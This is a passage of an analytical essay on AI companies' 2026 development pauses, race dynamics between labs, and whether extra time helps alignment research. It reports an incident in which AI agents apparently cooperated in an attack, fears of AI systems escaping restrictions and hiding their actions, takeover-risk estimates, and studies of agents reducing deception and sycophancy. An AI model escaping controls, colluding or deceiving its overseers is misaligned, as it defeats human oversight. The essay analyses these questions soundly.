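But these motives are hard to separate. People who worry about existential risk have long feared that AI systems would escape their restrictions, work together and hide what they were doing. An executive who shares this fear would see the Hugging Face attack as an early version of something much worse, while another might see it as a bad security bug. Both would stop the agents, but the worried executive might keep them stopped for longer and check more of the company's systems before restarting them. So concern about existential risk could have lengthened the pauses, even though incidents started them.

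The incident also seems to have changed how OpenAI's researchers spend their time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment increased by 77% from January to September, through new hires and transfers, and that it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the incident. Talks and retreats were unlikely to produce a change that large, but the figure doesn't show how much of the work is on aligning systems more capable than people.

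Anthropic's pre-training delay is the best candidate for restraint motivated by concern about existential risk. Amodei said that no incident prompted it and that better alignment was one of its main purposes. The other purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. Preventing theft matters for existential risk because a stolen model could end up with a less careful developer, but it also protects an expensive trade secret.

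Anthropic may have had other motives for the delay. It went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, and a reputation for caution may have been good for business. Nolan mentions rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but these spread in late November, a month after the prospectus disclosed the delay. The company was also under pressure from people who feared the technology. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If such criticism affected the company, concern about existential risk had some influence through outsiders, much as Grace had suggested it could.

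A delay is better evidence of sincerity if it hurts the company, but it is unclear how much this one hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, though it does suggest that they were not very worried about it.

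### What the companies released after September

The companies that endorsed slower development kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and then Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 soon overtook Carbon on one widely used index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By Thanksgiving, Google had also released Gemini Neon, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model called Sol. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

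Companies did restrict some of these releases. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Restricting access makes misuse less likely, but OpenAI still built the model and can learn from it.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in the months before it announced its pause. These releases don't show that Amodei broke his word, since he had said that pacing would not mean halting. Releases can also come months after training ends, as with GPT-4, so Opus 5.5 may have been nearly complete when Amodei published his essay. For the same reason, postponing a pre-training run from November to January would affect releases in 2027, not autumn 2026.

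### Did measured progress slow?

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient check for a slowdown. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record score of 174. If this is comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 167, the best score rose seven points in about ten weeks, compared with less than three at a rate of 15 points a year.

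The two scores may not be comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch has changed how it calculates the index, so a model's score can change without any change in the model. Bogaart and colleagues say that 174 is above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, so the data show no sign of a slowdown. But progress may not have accelerated by as much as subtracting one score from the other suggests.

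The record only moves when somebody releases a better model, so it often stays flat for weeks and then jumps. A few weeks earlier, the 23 October edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. No model had clearly beaten GPT-6 Astra in the seven weeks since its release, which included OpenAI's 11-day pause. Anyone looking then might have reached the opposite conclusion and credited the pause for the flat record.

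Even a completely effective pause of a few weeks would be hard to detect in such a series. At 15 points a year, the score rises about half a point in 11 days and about 1.7 points in six weeks. A single new model can move the record by more than that, and perhaps a change in Epoch's method can too.

The actual pauses were also incomplete. OpenAI's pause in August mostly affected reinforcement learning, and Anthropic postponed one pre-training run but continued other work. The index tracks the best model from any company, so if OpenAI stops for two weeks and Anthropic doesn't, the next record may still arrive on schedule. If all the leading companies stopped developing and releasing models for six months, the index would fall seven or eight points behind its trend, which would be hard to miss.

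Another problem is that nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the pauses. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. Suppose a company's score rose by 15 points one year and would have risen by 30 the next, but the company stopped work completely for six weeks. Its score would still rise by about 26.5 points. The stop reduced the gain by about 3.5 points, but anyone comparing the two years would see only a large acceleration.

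Measures of research ability show no obvious slowdown either. By OpenAI's own estimates, its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Two readings can't show what happened during the pauses in between. METR also found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research when it tested publicly available models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

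OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September. Part of this increase may just be researchers getting their tools back, because OpenAI had paused internal tool use by its most capable models for more than a third of September. If so, the pause did interrupt research, but within a month OpenAI was using its agents more heavily than before.

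A better measure of pre-training might help. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its pre-trained models over time and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as pre-training improves. Unlike Epoch's index, it leaves out gains from post-training. If Anthropic published such figures with the dates of its training runs, outsiders could see when its next base model arrived and how much better it was than the last. They would still need to know the original schedule to tell whether the model was six weeks late.

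## Why do companies that share the concern keep building?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best. A company's case for continuing depends largely on what its rivals would do if it stopped.

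### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each has to choose whether to slow down or continue. The payoffs in this table are made up, and A's are listed first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both companies would rather slow down together and get 6 each than continue together and get 4 each. But if B slows down, A gets 8 by continuing and only 6 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and only 1 by slowing down. So A does better by continuing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

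Trust alone doesn't solve it, because A would gain by continuing even if it were certain that B would slow down. Trust becomes useful if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. If each company slows down until the other cheats, and never slows down again after that, cheating gains 2 units once and loses 2 in every later round. A company therefore benefits from cheating only if the chance of another round is below 50%. That is a problem near AGI, because a company that expects to win the race outright with its next model does not expect another round.

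Verification makes cheating less profitable. If inspectors catch A early enough for B to start again, both get 4. With a chance *q* of being caught, A can expect 8 − 4*q* from cheating, which is less than 6 if *q* is above one half. Fining A 2 units when it is caught lowers that threshold to one third.

A large enough shared risk can also change the choice. Suppose each company that continues adds a probability *r* of a catastrophe in which both companies lose 20 units each. A should then slow down if *r* exceeds 10% when B slows down, or 15% when B continues. Between those values, each company wants to do whatever the other does, much as in Katja Grace's weapon game, so both will slow down if each trusts the other to do so.

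However, *r* is the risk that one company adds, which may be much smaller than the total. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one company continues and still 50% if both do. If B is going to continue, A loses 10 units on average whatever it does, and gains 3 by continuing too. A's leaders could be terrified, and glad to stop if B stopped, and still keep building, which is the alignment-first argument from one company's point of view.

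### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much they mind losing to each other.

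Start with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. A higher *µ* makes everyone more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

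The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas with *µ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, unless teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

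Inspections can be compatible with the result about information, because the harmful information in the model is about capability. An inspector could tell B that A is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how good A's AI models are. AI companies do nearly the reverse when they publish benchmark scores within days of each other and keep most of their safety work private. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and recommend merging teams where possible.

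The percentages aren't forecasts, because *µ* could have any value. Teams in the model also can't pause, and they all know how dangerous their shortcuts are, whereas Yudkowsky worried mainly about developers who don't know.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It removed this pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

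In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk of helping someone make a weapon was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had come to prioritise competitiveness over safety. Third, no company acting alone could meet some of the later requirements. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

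Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The careful developer corresponds to the company with a payoff of 1 in the two-company game.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This delay can't last longer than the lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well, it will delay until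 it does at least as well as they do. This second promise applies only when those competitors are already cooperating.

Neither situation seems to have applied in November 2026, so Anthropic apparently postponed its pre-training run without being required to. In April, it had added a note that it might pause in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

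OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar escape clauses into their policies before Anthropic dropped its pledge. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

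Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. METR's first post had an escape clause that let a company continue if others were racing ahead, as long as it told its employees and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Karnofsky thought the old policy's later requirements would have forced Anthropic to pause, potentially for years. He didn't expect other companies to follow, and he expected a lone pause to look like a false alarm, because there could be a long period when nobody can prove a model safe or convince the public that it is dangerous.

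Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and he may well be right about some developers. A company that sees little danger doesn't prefer a joint slowdown, so the game in the table doesn't describe its choice, and trusting other companies to slow down wouldn't make it stop.

But the change damaged trust in Anthropic's commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't. A rival deciding whether to slow down now has less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

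### Investors, antitrust law and China

Slowing down is also expensive. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Investors who pay such prices expect fast growth, and Amodei has called the company's delays costly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profits. But it needs investors to pay for its next chips. If a delay scares them off, the company may fall behind the frontier for much longer than the delay lasts.

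If no company can slow down alone, the obvious answer is an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how much smarter than people their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could look like one.

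A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 and held that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies can still ask the government for common rules, and each is free to slow down on its own. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies have no agreement to slow down, but not why each keeps building without one.

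The usual objection to a joint American slowdown is that China would not join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't (Axios). Amodei likewise calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

China might not take the lead even if it refused to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or widen.

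Limits on American compute would use up some of the lead, but perhaps less than people expect. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculations, losing half of it once would set a company back about three months. The delay would be longer if the company also had fewer chips for experiments. Still, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably restrict its companies without losing the lead.

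The argument about China also poorly explains the race between American companies. They are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, and a rule that slowed them all equally would not change their order. Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it covered everyone. He presumes that Amodei would still object, because Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and believes that companies can build it safely. If so, an agreement with China would remove only one of Amodei's three reasons for continuing.

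### The case for a careful company at the front

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it matters who builds it. A leading company can study the strongest models, where new kinds of failure are likely to appear first. It can also publish safety methods for others to use, and show lawmakers that a precaution is practical by taking it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them.

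There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of the first one, and California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish something similar. Karnofsky believes that without its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Blocking such requests slowed down products, annoyed some customers and required help from busy people in many departments, and he thinks a written requirement brought them together. But these improvements are mostly safeguards against misuse, which may not do much to align an AI more capable than its builders.

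Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that other companies copy the racing along with the safeguards, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, similarly complains that people praise Anthropic only because they judge it against its competitors. It also warns against expecting careless companies to fail on their own. Volkswagen and Boeing are still giants, even though Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and managers at Boeing played down a flaw in the 737 MAX that led to two crashes and 346 deaths.

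A careful company might lower the risk of catastrophe by joining the race to build AGI, but the benefit depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the first AGI determines whether there is a catastrophe. The risk is 30% if an existing company builds it and 15% if a careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a 25% chance of being first. By joining, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 30% to about 26%. If the extra competition makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 35%, the overall risk returns to 30%. If they copy the newcomer's safeguards instead and their risk falls to 25%, the overall risk is 22.5%.

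Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 15%, because they think nobody can build a superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods. If they are right, the newcomer's carefulness makes no difference even if it wins, and it can help only by changing what other companies and governments do. Much of the argument about Anthropic is therefore about how hard alignment is.

### Did the alarm create the competitors?

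People who feared AI founded several of the companies now racing to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk already regarded AI as an existential risk and distrusted Google's control of it. That December he helped found and fund OpenAI, which aimed to spread AI's benefits widely. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

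Yudkowsky may have contributed as well. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to an early investor. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, partly because they wanted to take safety more seriously. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, soon after he left OpenAI.

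These people took the warnings seriously. They believed that AI was dangerous but that somebody would build it anyway, so they concluded that they should build it themselves. This is close to the reaction Habryka feared. Anyone who accepts the alignment-first argument could reach the same conclusion.

It is hard to know what would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the company could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. OpenAI mainly added the conviction that much larger models would be worth the money. Somebody else would probably have tried it within a few years, especially as chips got cheaper. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which made Google hurry. Without OpenAI, Google might have had a longer lead and fewer rivals, which would usually be safer according to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. It is unclear whether Google would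 have used the lead to work on safety.

Anthropic's effect is even less clear. Its founders had been building large models at OpenAI and might have continued there, in which case starting the company mostly moved talent from one lab to another. Anthropic says it had a chatbot ready in 2022 but, fearing it would start a race, held it back until OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the other hand, Anthropic raised money that might never have gone into frontier AI, and OpenAI replaced the people who left. By late 2025, Anthropic was clearly advancing the frontier with models such as Opus 4.5.

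The history of OpenAI's founding is a better argument against alarming wealthy people who don't yet own an AI company about AI risk than against talking to the existing companies, which have already been founded. But worried employees can still leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did.

### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Some critics think the companies benefit from these warnings. Some argue that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. In June 2026, when Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself, the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Quartz said one of Amodei's essays on the dangers might be sincere, but called its timing "marketing-grade"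 because Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day.

Another version is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Compliance costs that are trivial for OpenAI could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting rules that would have burdened its smaller rivals too, which is evidence against a plan to shut out competitors. It would also make OpenAI's public calls for restraint harder to believe.

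A company's motives don't settle whether its warning is true, but they are a reason to give less weight to its word and more to that of people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio, a university professor, also signed the statement on extinction.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. These results don't rule out distraction among legislators, who have limited time, or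 funders, who have limited money. Some measures address both concerns, though. An outside auditor with access to a company's models can look for discrimination and for signs that a model is deceiving its developers.

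## Does extra time produce alignment progress?

If a company resisted all these pressures and stopped, alignment researchers would have more time, but they would still have to use it well. The delay would prevent a catastrophe only if it gave them enough time to finish their work.

Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, so the value someone should place on an extra year depends on how likely they think each possible duration is. Someone who thinks it could take anything up to 20 years, with every duration equally likely, should expect each extra year to raise the chance of success by five percentage points. If AGI is five years away, someone who is certain that alignment will take at least 30 years should expect a sixth year to give people another year of life but not to raise the chance of success.

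### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, gives a simple model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year projects that can be done in parallel. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. A field with 184 researchers would finish most of the work in five years but would need 25 to finish all of it.

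If AGI is 26 years away in this model, research that completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings AGI two years closer is a disaster, because it leaves 24 years for a problem that takes 25. Soares was criticising people who justify making AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment research. The model also implies that a late pause may be worth less than Larsen and his co-authors expected. They thought AI assistants would make a late year worth several early ones, which may be right for work that divides easily. But someone five years into a 25-year problem still needs 20 more, and a late year provides only one of them unless the assistants can speed up that person's thinking.

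Soares thinks that studying how existing models behave is the easiest work to divide among researchers, and that inventing the right concepts for thinking about minds is the hardest. He thinks a field may have to train a generation of researchers on half-right ideas before one of them can see what is wrong with those ideas.

A reader objected that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering goes faster when more people work on it, as wartime technology shows. Another replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has specified it, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. A third doubted that a complete theory is necessary. Developers might manage with a "craft" of alignment that works on systems slightly more capable than today's, and then use those systems to improve the craft before building the next ones. The craft would always have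 to stay ahead of capabilities, and this reader admitted that it would probably take an agreement not to build systems faster than people learn to align them.

More people can also help with a slow problem if nobody knows which approach is right. Suppose each approach takes one person ten years and has a 5% chance of working. Ten people trying different approaches have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and forty people have an 87% chance. But nobody succeeds before the tenth year, so a pause that ends in the ninth is too short to produce a solution.

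AI researchers might shorten this kind of work by thinking faster. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, the speed that Forethought considered, would get through 25 years of pure thought in ten months. If a fifth of those years were spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, the problem would still take almost six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research on technology in general is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the ability to divide that effort and combine the results. Software that lets many AI agents work as a team raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The limit also slows capabilities research, so it puts alignment at a disadvantage only if alignment has more of this slow work left.

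### Do researchers need stronger models to study?

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He writes that slowing down to align them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

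This argument has some merit. One of Soares's readers pointed out that people can't make sense of what a small network trained on handwritten digits has learned to detect, but mostly can with a much larger network trained on photographs. And researchers could not have learned from any 2023 model how 700 agents would cooperate in an attack.

But Amodei's argument also weakens the case for building stronger models now. If current models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could study them throughout a long pause without running out of things to learn. Alignment research is a reason to build the next model only if researchers could learn something from it that they can't learn from today's models, and could do so before it becomes dangerous.

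*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses when a developer with a limited lead should pause. It could pause as soon as it doubts that it can control anything smarter, or continue until its AI systems are good enough to take over alignment research and then pause to make sure the handover is safe. Continuing risks an AI takeover. In one scenario, the roadmap still allows some of this risk at the earlier stages so that the developer has more time left to prepare the handover. This makes sense only if the AI systems turn out to be good at alignment research.

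### How much time do people think would help?

Yudkowsky said in 2023 that a few years would not be enough to solve alignment. He expects current methods to fail as systems get smarter, so more years of the same work would not produce a solution. He still wanted a worldwide stop, and hoped people would use it to find ways to make humans more intelligent. That would take much longer than any pause the companies have discussed.

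In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort to prevent one, and at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In 2026 he estimated the risk at about 20% if Anthropic has a three-month lead. He thought a lead of two or three years, if used well, would lower the risk substantially, but he didn't expect anyone to have one.

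Greenblatt assumes that current methods would fail on an AI vastly more capable than people. He sees the main hope in weaker AI systems automating safety research, so that the methods improve along with the systems. Three months of work could then produce far more research than it does now. His figures are personal judgements from different dates, and the cases differ in effort and cooperation as well as time, so they don't isolate the effect of an extra year. Still, about four-fifths of the fall from 75% to 7% occurs between the case where hardly anyone tries and the case where a fairly careful company leads by three months. On his numbers, persuading the leader to try at all could matter more than lengthening its lead.

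Amodei expects that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. This seems to assume that the dangerous failures will resemble those researchers can already find, and that careful developers can fix most of them. Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

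Eli Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He and his colleagues don't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.

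Lifland and Amodei disagree less about the extra year than it seems, because a year that cut the risk from 40% to 20% would reduce it greatly but still leave it far from very small. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland took him to mean that a slowdown in the United States alone could probably achieve this. If Lifland is right about how long the research takes, no American lead is long enough for that.

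### Failures that researchers can measure

The more hopeful estimates depend on AI systems doing much of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents do this work. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

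For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. Each agent could read the others' results before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

A separate program scored each retrained model on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the retrained model had closed. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. It also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

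The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the longer conversations that an auditing program used to provoke bad behaviour. But the methods did not eliminate the failures. For example, in two sets of runs on agreeing with mistaken users, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

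Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

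They suggest a division of labour instead, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and each human researcher cost $150. At the agents' price, a short pause could be long enough to get an enormous amount of the work that Soares considers divisible done.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This experiment is closer to what researchers would need near AGI, since Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than the model it retrained. However, the models are only two points apart on Epoch's Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year.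 The audit also measured exactly what Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve.

### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to GPUs. An original author then reviewed each of the agent's papers as if it were a conference submission. Both reviewers rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of the questions, how to control the personas that language models adopt, was close to alignment research.

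The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, but their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five. When AI reviewers found serious flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

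A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same way. But two questions are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. The agents did well when they could soon see from a score whether an idea had worked, and badly when they had to decide for themselves what would answer the question. If alignment mainly requires many small improvements to measurable behaviour, agents like these could make even a few months of extra time very productive. If it requires new concepts, they would save researchers a lot of programming but leave most of the thinking to people.

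### Systems more capable than their overseers

Fixing a long list of known failures may not make a more capable system safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) point out that developers can't safely measure what they most care about, which is whether an AI would do serious harm if it had the chance. Developers instead rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues think people are unreliable at such judgements. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Alignment researchers might discover a similar mistake only after someone has deployed the system, when it may be too late to correct it.

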